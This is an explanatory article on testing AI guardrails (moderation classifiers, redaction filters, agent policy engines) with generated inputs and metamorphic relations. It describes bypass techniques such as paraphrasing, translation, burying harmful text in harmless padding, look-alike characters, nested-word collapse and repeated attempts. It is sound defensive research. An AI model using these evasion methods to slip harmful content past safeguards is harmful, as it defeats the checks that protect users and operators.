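# Property-based and metamorphic testing of AI guardrails

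## Guardrails, red-team sets and generated tests

A guardrail is a component outside an AI system's main model that checks and can block the model's inputs, its outputs or the actions the system is about to take. A bank's chatbot might use one guardrail to check each customer's message, another to check each reply and a third to check each attempt to move money. Developers usually train the main model to refuse harmful requests too, but testers can examine guardrails on their own because they are separate from the model.

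Developers usually test a guardrail by running it on a fixed collection of harmful prompts and counting how many it misses. Software engineers have long tested programs another way: they write a generator, a small program that produces thousands of random inputs, and check the results against general rules instead of a list of right answers. Property-based testing and metamorphic testing are both methods of this kind, and researchers have started to apply them to guardrails.

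### Kinds of guardrail

The most familiar guardrail is a classifier, which takes a piece of text and returns a score or a label such as safe or unsafe. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output classifier checks the reply before it reaches the user. A classifier that is itself a trained model is called a guard model. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a current classifier service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Classmethod's developer write-up, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, it returns confidence scores for a piece of content, and the application's operator chooses the score at which to block. Many commercial services mix methods. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports, based on companies' technical documents, that moderation software for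 social media typically combines neural networks with fixed rules. Baidu, for instance, pairs a deep neural network with a long list of banned words.

A redaction filter lets text through but masks parts of it. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, finds personal information in eight categories, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. If a sentence says where Ben Morgan lives, the filter replaces his name and address with category labels. It is a small model (1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active) that labels every word fragment in one pass. Such a filter can also run outside live conversations, and OpenAI suggests using it in pipelines that prepare training data, build search indexes, keep logs and pass records to reviewers.

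The third kind, the policy engine, deals with the actions of AI agents, which are models that can call tools, such as a function that issues refunds. It allows or denies each call by evaluating explicit rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a current example, in which a gateway intercepts each of the agent's tool requests and checks it against rules in Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS developed. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes two rules for an online shop. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. It therefore denies a $600 refund, and also a $50 refund on a 100-day-old order. The same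 request always gets the same decision, which isn't true of every trained model.

Predictable decisions can still be wrong. The engine's code may contain a bug, or the engine may correctly apply a rule that does not mean what its writer intended. In an AWS example of the second problem, a shop offers a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The edited rule is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it would not have received under the old rule.

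Different kinds of guardrail can also be combined. In the set-up that Classmethod's developer describes, a guard classifier scores the text, and a policy engine makes the final decision by comparing the score with a threshold in a Cedar rule at the gateway.

### How developers measure a guardrail

A curated red-team set is a fixed collection of harmful or adversarial prompts that people have chosen or written. (A red team is a group that plays the attacker.) Testers normally add harmless prompts to check whether the guardrail blocks them by mistake. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guardrail lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. For example, if a guardrail lets through 40 of 1,000 harmful prompts and blocks 30 of 1,000 harmless ones, its false negative rate is 4% and its false positive rate is 3%.

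The false negative and false positive rates mean little separately. A filter that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero, but its false positive rate is 100%. Lowering the threshold of a scoring classifier reduces false negatives and increases false positives, which can be a serious problem when most traffic is harmless. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter with a 3% false positive rate blocks about 30 harmless messages for every harmful one it sees.

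Results for redaction filters usually include a slightly different pair of figures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the filter finds, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of the filter's detections that are actually sensitive. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high.

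One weakness of a fixed test set is that a model can learn it. If the prompts or close copies of them end up in training data, a good score may show only that the model was trained on them. A milder problem arises even without copying, because every collection has its own conventions and a model can learn those too. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, and got an F1 score of 0.545. The score rose to 0.879 after further training on 1% of SPY's training portion, and to 0.962 after 10%. OpenAI measured this on examples outside the training portion, so memorising doesn't explain the gain. But SPY counts only the question-writer's own details as private and contains unusual kinds of account number, and much of the gain presumably comes from the model learning those conventions. That is useful to someone whose data resemble SPY,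 but it is also a reason to distrust a high score on any collection when similar data were used in training.

The other weakness is that the set may lack a whole kind of input. On PII-Masking-300k, a large multilingual benchmark, Privacy Filter's recall is 98%. OpenAI also used language models to generate three sets of about 1,200 simple English examples each. Words that identify the sensitive item come before it in the first set ("This is my home landline number", then the number), come after it in the second, and are absent from the third. Recall was 86.3%, 70.5% and 58.4% respectively. For phone numbers alone, it was 91.9%, 57.4% and 31.8%.

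The set without clues is a harsh test, since a bare string of digits may not be a phone number at all. The drop of nearly sixteen points between clue-first and clue-last is more informative, because the reader gets the same information in both. The gap between the benchmark's 98% and the 86.3% is harder to interpret. The texts differ in more than the position of the clue, and the same model card also lists 95.6% recall for an English clue-first set of identical size, without explaining the difference. Still, the effect of word order could only be found with inputs that deliberately varied the order, not from the benchmark score.

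### The oracle problem

If fixed sets are too narrow, computers can generate any number of new inputs, but each one needs a right answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. In a red-team set, the oracle is a person's label marking a prompt as harmful, so a guardrail that lets the prompt through has failed.

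Labels are expensive, and Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that they cannot keep up with language models, whose behaviour shifts with small changes of phrasing and whose failures may appear only across millions of inputs. Labels are also sometimes wrong. When OpenAI's staff examined Privacy Filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k, they found that many were errors in the benchmark. A stronger language model reviewed the disputed cases and identified about 10,000 sensitive items that the benchmark had left unlabelled. People checked 100 of those decisions and agreed with all of them. The model also reviewed labelled items that might not have been sensitive, but there it agreed with people only 85% of the time, and OpenAI left those labels alone. A model can therefore do some of the labelling, but how much has to be checked each time.

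Barr and colleagues classify test oracles by their source. An oracle may come from a formal specification, from something related to the program, such as an earlier version, or from implicit knowledge of what would be a fault in any program, such as a crash. When none of these is available, a person has to check the output. These oracles are hard to apply to guardrails. A policy engine's written rules are at least the beginnings of a specification, but a computer can't directly check a rule like "block harmful text". The implicit oracle is little help because a guardrail that passes a dangerous prompt returns "safe" and keeps running.

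### Four borrowed methods

Fuzzing is the crudest method software engineers have for testing with generated inputs. For example, a tester might pipe 100,000 random characters into a program that formats equations and see whether it fails. The idea came to one of the researchers during a storm, when noise on the phone line he was using to log in to a computer kept crashing ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then fed random characters to 88 standard utilities across seven versions of UNIX. Depending on the version, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Wilson (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, recounts that when Miller and other colleagues repeated the exercise some thirty years later, 12% of the programs still failed on Linux, 19% on FreeBSD and 15% on macOS. Modern fuzzers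 improve on random inputs by mutating earlier ones and using feedback from each run to choose the next. But the original study counted only crashes and hangs as failures, and testing a guardrail requires a better criterion for failure.

In property-based testing, the tester states a property that must hold for every input of a given kind. For example, reversing a list twice must give back the original list. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell that takes such a property, tries it on 100 random inputs and prints any counterexample. The inputs come from a generator, which the tester can adjust.

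Adjusting the generator matters a good deal. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 43 of them inserted an item into an empty list, because long random lists are seldom sorted and most had been discarded. In a larger example, a program that matches logical expressions, more than 95% of the relevant tests were similarly trivial until they wrote a better generator, which reduced the share to 20–25%. They called the result of such trivial tests a "false sense of security". Testing a guardrail on a hundred thousand generated prompts carries the same risk if nearly all of them are easy to classify.

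Random counterexamples tend to be large and messy. Shrinking automatically reduces a failing input to a smaller one that still fails. The original QuickCheck lacked this feature, but Andy Gill, an early user, added a function that proposed smaller variants of a failing input and found that it sometimes considerably reduced the time needed to understand a bug. Later tools made shrinking standard. With a guardrail, shrinking could reduce a page-long prompt to the few words that matter. The shorter prompt must still be harmful, though, and deciding whether it is raises the oracle problem again.

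Property-based testing is now common outside Haskell, and language models can write the properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describe an AI agent that reads a piece of software, works out what ought to be true of it and tests that with Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, the agent found a function for drawing random samples that occasionally returned negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones. The agent filed 984 reports in the main run. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs. A failed test can also mean that the property is wrong. For example, the agent reported a function that returned dates for Easter that were not Sundays, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function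 was using a different calendar.

A property can also be true but too weak. The same article illustrates the method with a sorting function and the property that each number in the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. Satisfying a property is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a tester may need several properties to rule out absurd cases.

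Metamorphic testing is for programs whose individual answers are hard to check. On a map of two-way roads, the shortest distance from one town to another must equal the shortest distance back, so a tester who doesn't know the distance can still run the program in both directions and compare the results. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives this example and starts from the observation that testers throw away tests that pass, although these still contain useful information. In another of its examples, a faulty search program correctly reports that 25 is at position six in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The method uses that result to create two new tests, searches for the neighbouring numbers 18 and 40, and the program fails to find either.

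The rule that links the tests is a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it, for a program that computes a function f, as a relation R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) over two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct. In practice, a tester picks a seed input, changes it in a known way to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks the relation. The paper gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label, so f(x₁) = f(x₂). If the labels differ, the program has a fault, whichever label is wrong. Terragni points out that one relation can serve as the oracle for any number of seeds.

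The natural metamorphic relation for guardrails is that a harmful prompt stays blocked after a change that keeps its meaning. However, a filter that allows everything also passes this test, because it gives the same answer to the seed prompt and the follow-up. Testers therefore need some seeds with known labels, so metamorphic testing extends a labelled set but doesn't replace it. Chen and colleagues made much the same point in 1998, when they proposed the method as a companion to other ways of choosing tests.

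Differential testing uses another program as its oracle. If several compilers are given the same C program and one result differs, at least one compiler probably has a bug. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, developed the method at DIGITAL. He found that random characters seldom got past a compiler's first stage, so he built a generator from a grammar, a set of rules for producing valid inputs, and improved the tests through seven levels, up to complete programs that resembled real ones. Disagreement doesn't prove a fault, because the C standard leaves some choices open and correct compilers may handle them differently. Two programs may also agree because they share a mistake. This suggests that the method is better suited to policy engines, where two implementations of the same rules should agree exactly, than to guard models from two companies that define harm differently.

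The four methods overlap because a tester can combine different ways of producing inputs with different ways of judging outputs. Generators and fuzzers produce inputs, while properties, relations and second implementations judge outputs. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck for what amounts to differential testing when they compared a complicated theorem prover with a simpler one on random inputs and found three bugs. The rule that reversing a list twice gives back the original involves two runs of one function, so it would also count as a metamorphic relation. McKeeman classed differential testing as a form of random testing, and he also made small random edits to his test programs, as a fuzzer would.

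Metamorphic testing came to guardrails from machine learning, where correct answers are often hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues give a short history. Xie and others wrote eleven relations for two simple classifiers: k-nearest neighbours, which labels an item by the labelled examples closest to it, and naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately. Dwarakanath and others wrote eight for support vector machines, another classical method, and for ResNet, a neural network for images. Zhang and others generated driving scenes in different weather and checked that a self-driving system's output stayed consistent. Work on language models was sparse until ChatGPT was released in late 2022, then grew quickly. The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies that connect metamorphic testing with language models. In one of the larger efforts, Terragni's group gathered 191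 relations from the research literature and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests failed. Those models are now old, so the failure rate is mostly of historical interest. The group's check for false alarms is probably of more lasting value. Of 937 violations they examined by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In many of the others, the change had altered the meaning of the text, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

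That last figure matters for guardrails, where the question is whether generated tests find bypasses that curated sets miss. A bypass is a harmful input or forbidden action that a guardrail lets through. Many failed tests do not settle the question, because an altered prompt may no longer be harmful, in which case the guardrail was right to pass it. A guardrail that blocks every altered prompt may also be reacting to strange-looking text rather than to harm. A tester can discover this only by making the same alterations to harmless prompts and counting how many the guardrail blocks.

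## Properties a guardrail should satisfy

To test a guardrail on generated inputs, a tester needs a property, which is a statement about the guardrail's outputs that should be true for every input of a given kind. Different properties suit classifiers, redaction filters and policy engines. All these properties have exceptions, and a test that ignores them reports faults that don't exist.

### Same meaning, same label

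Suppose a classifier gives each text x a harm score g(x) between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks x if g(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the operator has set. Let T be a change to the text, such as a paraphrase. Label invariance is the property that x and T(x) get the same label whenever T preserves meaning:

g(x) ≥ τ if and only if g(T(x)) ≥ τ.

Most published relations have this form. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) lists eleven relations for content moderation, all of which require the label to stay the same. Each relation in its catalogue is an implication, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, where Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs (for example, x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁) and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs (the labels are equal). If x₂ is a bad paraphrase and Rᵢ is therefore false, the test provides no information about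 the classifier.

The property concerns labels because scores can reasonably move a little, but labels are a crude measure. With τ = 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a failure and a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines two alternatives for classifiers that detect spam accounts and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. In both, T changes only features that an attacker can alter cheaply. The "stability" property limits how far the score can move, requiring |g(x) − g(T(x))| ≤ c for a constant c. The "high confidence" property requires that if g(x) ≥ δ, for a high threshold such as δ = 0.98, then g(T(x)) ≥ τ. This allows a borderline text to change its label, but a text that the classifier blocks confidently must stay blocked.

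The main difficulty with label invariance is knowing whether T preserved the meaning. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 1,836 altered versions of 97 harmful prompts. It examined whether the models themselves refused, rather than whether a guardrail blocked the prompt, but the relation is the same. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 apparent cases in which a model refused the original and complied with the altered version. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these (6.1%). In the others, the prompt had lost its harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

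Some testers ask a language model to discard paraphrases whose meaning has changed. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* and tested their judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. About 64% of the pairs the judge accepted as equivalent really matched. Counting only its most confident verdicts raised this to about 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the matching pairs. One of the paraphrases in the paper turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". A guard model rated the original as probably unsafe and the paraphrase as probably safe. This may not be a failure of invariance, because keeping everybody out and keeping intruders out are different instructions.

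### Adding harmless text

An attacker who can't disguise a harmful passage can try to bury it. The matching property is that harmless text never lowers the score. If h is harmless and x ⊕ h is x with h added, then

g(x ⊕ h) ≥ g(x).

A guardrail is monotonic if adding features to an input never lowers its risk score. The idea comes from older work on spam and malware. Suppose a malware detector adds 5 points for a piece of malicious code, subtracts 1 for each feature typical of ordinary apps, and blocks any total above 0. An attacker who adds five ordinary features brings the total to 0 and gets through, although the malicious code still runs. A detector that takes the maximum instead of the sum still gives 5, however many ordinary features the attacker adds. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built an Android malware detector on this principle, and none of the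 five families of attack they tried evaded it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows more generally that, with suitable processing of the features, every classifier that is robust to such additions can be written as a monotonic one.

Monotonicity can make a detector less accurate, because it can no longer treat ordinary features as evidence that an app is benign. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector that lost about 13% of its detection rate, though they report that their own design avoids the loss. Chen, Liao and colleagues trained a spam-account classifier to satisfy five properties at once. It caught 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an unconstrained classifier, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

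Adding words to a message can change what the original words do, unlike adding code to a malicious program, which doesn't stop the malicious code from running. "Your account is locked, reply with your password" is a phishing message, but putting "Never answer a message like this one:" in front of it makes it a warning, so the score should fall. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes classifiers that miss this difference and block people who quote hateful language to object to it. The paper also points out that a speaker can use quotation to hide a real intention, so a classifier can't simply trust quotation marks.

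Monotonicity is therefore safe to test only with additions that have no bearing on the harmful passage. A paragraph about the weather is usually suitable, but a sentence that introduces, quotes or comments on the passage isn't. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter version to retrieved documents, the pages a system looks up and adds to the user's question. It requires the guardrail to give every question the same verdict with and without the documents. A guardrail therefore also fails if harmless documents cause it to block a harmless question, which monotonicity allows. The paper limits this requirement to general-purpose guardrails, whose verdicts shouldn't depend on specialist knowledge. A medical guardrail might properly change its verdict on a question about doses after reading the relevant guideline.

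### Parts and wholes

A closely related property is that a text scores no lower than its most harmful part. If x consists of parts x₁, …, xₙ, then

g(x) ≥ max(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)).

This implies monotonicity, since x is part of x ⊕ h. Cho and colleagues list a version for fake-news detection, in which the combination of two texts is false if at least one of them is false. That version follows from logic, but the version for harm does not, and quotations and warnings violate it for the reason already given.

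The inequality goes only one way because a text can be more harmful than any of its parts. Several questions that look harmless separately may together ask for something dangerous. A developer can guarantee the property by scoring the whole text and each sentence separately, then taking the highest score. But every sentence then adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it blocks a harmless document of 50 sentences with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the developer cuts the text into blocks of fixed length instead of sentences, the guarantee no longer holds, because a few extra words at the start move every boundary and may split a harmful sentence in two.

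### Repeated runs

The simplest relation in the catalogue is that the same input should get the same answer twice. Guard models can violate it because some sample their answers at random, and services that run large models can return slightly different results even with the randomness turned off. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed metamorphic tests of language models nine times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, including the original, while 62% failed in at least six.

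A tester who runs each prompt once will therefore count some noise as failures. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, show how to subtract this noise. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next tool call is safe. They translated the user's request into up to five languages and left the tool call, the agent's history and the correct label unchanged. They also ran a placebo that only tidied the spaces in the request. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is the flip rate after translation minus the flip rate after the placebo.

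This made a large difference for some guards. When the requests contained typing errors, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, changed 12.4% of its verdicts, about the same as the 12.7% it changed under the placebo. TS-Guard, a small model trained to judge agents' actions, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% under the placebo, so about half of its changes were due to the language. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted rate rose from 1.5 percentage points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Some requests showed much larger effects. For one that asked for a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's 26 steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish.

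Subtracting noise is right when measuring a translation's effect, but the noise is also a weakness. If a guard lets a harmful prompt through 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeatability isn't always desirable, however, because a guardrail that tracks a user's history may have good reason to block the twentieth attempt after allowing a similar one earlier. Testers need to reset any such history between runs.

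### A guard that blocks everything

A useless guardrail can pass every test described so far. If g(x) = 1 for every x, the label never changes, the score never falls, no input scores lower than any of its parts, and repeated runs always agree.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property alone is easy to satisfy, by blocking everything or by passing everything, so a guard needs both. Amer et al. prove that if a language model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard, and an exact guard would itself provide the algorithm. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a rule against programs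 that would do something harmful when run does not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. For a policy like that, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted texts. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use, so guardrails can still be useful, but for some policies a tester has to measure both kinds of error because no design can remove both.

Real guards can also look good on a test because they lean towards one label. In the translation study, Qwen 3.8 27B blocked 100% of the unsafe steps in English and in all five other languages, while Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 97.7% in every language. Qwen would rank higher on a test of harmful inputs alone, but it also blocked 35% of the safe steps in English, compared with 1.2% for Gemini. Pinneri and Louizos found the opposite bias when they trained guard models to score paraphrases alike. One training method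 reduced label flips partly by pushing all the scores towards "safe", which they call robust "in a trivial sense".

The flip rate can't reveal either problem. She et al. stress that it doesn't measure accuracy, because a guard that is always wrong never flips. They therefore use labels to separate negative flips (right to wrong) from positive flips (wrong to right).

To check whether a guard is responding to harm or to the changes made to a prompt, testers usually add a control set, a group of harmless prompts changed in the same way as the harmful ones. Suppose a guard blocks 95% of misspelt harmful prompts. If it also blocks 90% of misspelt harmless prompts, it is mostly detecting misspelling, but if it blocks only 2% of them, it can evidently detect harm despite the misspelling. The harmless prompts must resemble the harmful ones in length, topic and style, because otherwise the guard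 could use those differences to tell the two groups apart.

Directional relations go further by changing the harm itself and requiring the answer to change. If D is an edit that makes a harmful text harmless, then

g(x) ≥ τ and g(D(x)) < τ.

For example, D might turn "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" into "How can I stop someone poisoning my neighbour's dog?" Nearly all the words are the same, so a guard that reacts to "poison" blocks both and fails. Guards that block everything or pass everything also fail. Relations like this, where the answer should change, are rare in work on harmful text. Of the ten relations Cho and colleagues list for detecting toxic language, only one, which replaces words with their antonyms, should change the answer.

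One reason may be that directional relations are harder to automate. A small edit often changes too little. For example, replacing one insult with a compliment may leave a second insult in place. Adding "not" doesn't reliably remove harm either, since "I'm not asking how to poison a dog, but what would work?" is still a request for poison. A person usually has to write or check the pairs, which reduces the advantage over a labelled test set.

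Directional relations can also show whether a guard uses an input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Gemini 3.8 Flash again without the user's request, and it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, apparently because the agent's history contained everything the model needed. Its perfect stability under translation therefore doesn't show that it understood the request in Amharic. A better test would keep the tool call and change the request. For example, a payment to a landlord is fine if the user asked the agent to pay the rent, but not if the user only asked for the account balance.

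### Redaction filters

A filter returns text instead of a label, so its properties compare texts. Write f(x) for the filter's output.

A filter f is idempotent if a second pass changes nothing, so that f(f(x)) = f(x). If the second pass removes something, the first pass either missed it or created it. This property is easy to test because the tester doesn't need to know what the filter should have removed. The test isn't valid for every filter. For example, a filter that replaces real names with invented ones may harmlessly replace the invented names on the second pass.

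Another property is that no protected item remains in f(x). A generator can avoid the oracle problem by planting the item itself. For example, it can make up a phone number, insert it into a text and check that the number is absent from the output. A simple search can give false alarms. If a filter removes the name of a woman called Rose, the search may flag a mention of the flower that the filter was right to keep. A search can also miss leaks, such as a number with only half its digits masked or a sentence that identifies someone without naming them.

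The last property is that the filter leaves harmless text unchanged: f(x) = x if x contains nothing protected. What counts as harmless depends on the policy, and a tester may need to ignore trivial differences such as extra spaces. Without this property, a filter that deletes everything would pass, since its output is always empty. A filter that does nothing is idempotent and leaves harmless text unchanged, so it fails only the check for protected items.

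### A worked example

A filter that reads a text once, from left to right, and deletes the word "secret" wherever it occurs can fail the idempotence test. It works on any ordinary sentence, but not on "sesecretcret", which is "secret" with a second copy inserted after the second letter. The filter deletes the six letters in the middle, which joins the "se" and the "cret" on either side, so the output f(x) is "secret". A second pass deletes that too, so f(f(x)) is empty while f(x) is not.

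Tests using random letters would almost never find this fault. A twelve-letter string exposes it only if the filter deletes six letters and the other six spell "secret". The string must therefore be one "secret" inserted between two letters of another, because inserting it at either end gives "secretsecret", and the filter correctly deletes both copies. Only 5 of the 26¹² (about 9.5 × 10¹⁶) twelve-letter strings meet this condition, or about 5 in 10¹⁷. At a million tests a second, finding one would take about 600 years on average. Only about one random string in 44 million contains "secret", so the filter deletes nothing in nearly every test. Claessen and Hughes had the same problem with their sorted lists.

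A better generator finds the fault much sooner. If it uses only the letters s, e, c, r and t, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible strings, and the average wait at the same speed falls to 49 seconds. If it instead inserts the word into itself at one of the seven positions, chosen at random, each test exposes the fault with probability 5/7, and the chance of missing it in ten tests is (2/7)¹⁰, or about 4 in a million.

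Such a generator is more useful when the filter has a long list of words, because whoever writes it has already guessed the fault and could check a short list by hand. Suppose the filter deletes every "password" first and then every "secret". Given "passsecretword", it finds no "password", deletes "secret" and outputs "password". For a list of 500 words, there are 250,000 ways to choose one word and insert it into another, even before choosing a position. A computer can try all of these, which a person is unlikely to do by hand.

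A generator usually embeds the nested word in longer text, so the first failure might be "my sesecretcret plans for Friday". Shrinking can remove "my" and "plans for Friday" because the test still fails without them, but removing any single letter of "sesecretcret" makes the test pass. The tool therefore reports those twelve letters. No shorter input can fail, because a failure requires the filter to delete six letters and leave six.

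One repair is to repeat the deletion until nothing changes. This always stops, since each pass that changes anything removes at least six letters, and when it stops there is no "secret" left. The other repair is to replace the word with a marker such as "[removed]". The marker prevents the text on either side from joining to form the word, so one pass is enough. The marker must not contain the word itself. If it were "[secret removed]", a second pass would replace the "secret" inside the marker, and the idempotence test would catch that too.

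Both repairs satisfy idempotence and leave no "secret" in the output, but the filter still turns "secretary" into "ary", or into "[removed]ary" with the marker. Only a test with harmless text finds this fault. A filter that matches whole words would leave both "secretary" and "sesecretcret" unchanged, and the operator would have to decide whether the latter counts as a leak.

This fault has long been known in software security. *CWE-182*, a 2006 entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value" and gives examples from real products. One web filter deleted script tags, which can carry hostile code into a page. When one tag was nested inside another, deleting the inner tag joined the pieces of the outer one into a new tag. Several other products deleted certain sequences of dots and slashes to keep users out of private folders, but the deletions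 created new ones. MITRE recommends converting an input to its standard form before checking it, and accepting only known good inputs instead of searching for bad ones. The second recommendation works for file names, but developers can't list in advance everything that a chatbot's users may legitimately say.

### Policy engines

Rules are precise enough for properties that hold exactly. Let P be a set of permitting and forbidding rules, and let r be a request. An engine that decides as Cedar's does has three properties:

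- Denial by default: if no permitting rule applies to r, the engine denies r.
- Prohibitions override permissions: if any forbidding rule applies to r, the engine denies r, whatever else applies.
- An added prohibition never turns a denial into permission: if the engine denies r under P, it also denies r under P with one more forbidding rule.

The last property is a metamorphic relation. It holds because a new prohibition leaves the permitting rules unchanged and can only add reasons for denial. A test can generate random rules and requests, add a random prohibition, and check whether any denial becomes a permission.

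None of the three properties suits every engine. An engine that only blocks a short list of dangerous commands allows everything else by design, so it doesn't deny by default. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a permission near the top of the list overrides a prohibition lower down. Even the relation about added prohibitions can fail when one rule depends on the result of another. For example, a hospital might grant emergency access to a patient's record only when the ordinary rules deny access. If it adds a prohibition on ordinary access, a request for emergency access that was previously denied may now be permitted, as the hospital intended.

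The relation also covers only new rules, not edits to old ones. Adding a condition to a prohibition makes it apply to fewer requests and can easily let something through, as happened in AWS's bulk-discount example.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cedar's engine ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and the record of one order has no date. The engine can't evaluate the prohibition, so it skips it, and a rule that permits refunds below $500 may then allow the refund. Prohibitions still formally override permissions, because the skipped prohibition never applied, but the shop may have paid a refund it meant to forbid. Cedar's validator checks rules in advance against a description of the data. If the rules pass and every request fits the description, type errors of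 this kind can't occur. A test generator should therefore produce some requests with missing fields, to check whether anything stops them before they reach the engine.

The block-everything objection applies to policy engines too. An engine that denies every request satisfies all three properties, and also the rule that the order of the policies makes no difference. AWS's engineers have proved that rule and the first two properties for Cedar. To rule out an engine that denies everything, a tester has to add the converse property that the engine must allow r if a permitting rule applies to r and no forbidding rule does.

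## Metamorphic tests of text, image and audio moderation services

Moderation services, which websites use to screen comments, pictures and recordings, were among the first guardrails that researchers tested with metamorphic relations. A group centred on the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested text and image services in 2023 and audio services in 2025. Each time, the group collected real posts in which people had disguised harmful content, turned each kind of disguise into a metamorphic relation, and applied it to content that the services normally blocked. Two of the products are about to close and the others have had time to change, so the failure rates it measured do not show how well the filters work today.

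### Relations taken from real messages

For the text study, *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sampled 2,000 messages at random from collections of tweets, text messages, shopping comments and Chinese forum posts. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic (abusive, pornographic or spam) and whether its writer had deliberately disguised it to get past a filter. By majority vote, they labelled 1,476 messages as toxic and 121 of those as deliberately disguised.

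The group sorted the 121 messages into eleven kinds of change. Six alter characters, for example by swapping letters for look-alikes or adding symbols. Four alter words by using sound-alikes, abbreviations, another language or extra spaces. The last surrounds the harmful sentence with harmless text. Each kind became a relation requiring that a toxic message keep the label "toxic" after the change. Sound-alikes were the most common change, found in 36.4% of the messages, while the rarest relation is based on a single message. The shares add up to about 119%, presumably because some writers combined several changes.

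It is sensible to start from real messages, because testers often invent changes that nobody uses. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, used an existing rule-based tool to misspell offensive words, then searched for those misspellings in real comments. Only 51.6% had each been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters, and only 7.1% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments.

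*MTTM* only partly avoids this problem, because it took the kinds of change from real users but left the wording to a generator. For each dataset, the generator picks 20 words that are common in toxic text and rare in ordinary text, then changes every occurrence. It reduces a word to its initials even if nobody would understand the result, whereas people usually choose abbreviations their readers know.

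### Seed filtering and the error finding rate

The text study tested three commercial services, from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and two research models, one for detecting abuse and one for detecting spam. Google's service was Perspective, a free tool from its subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

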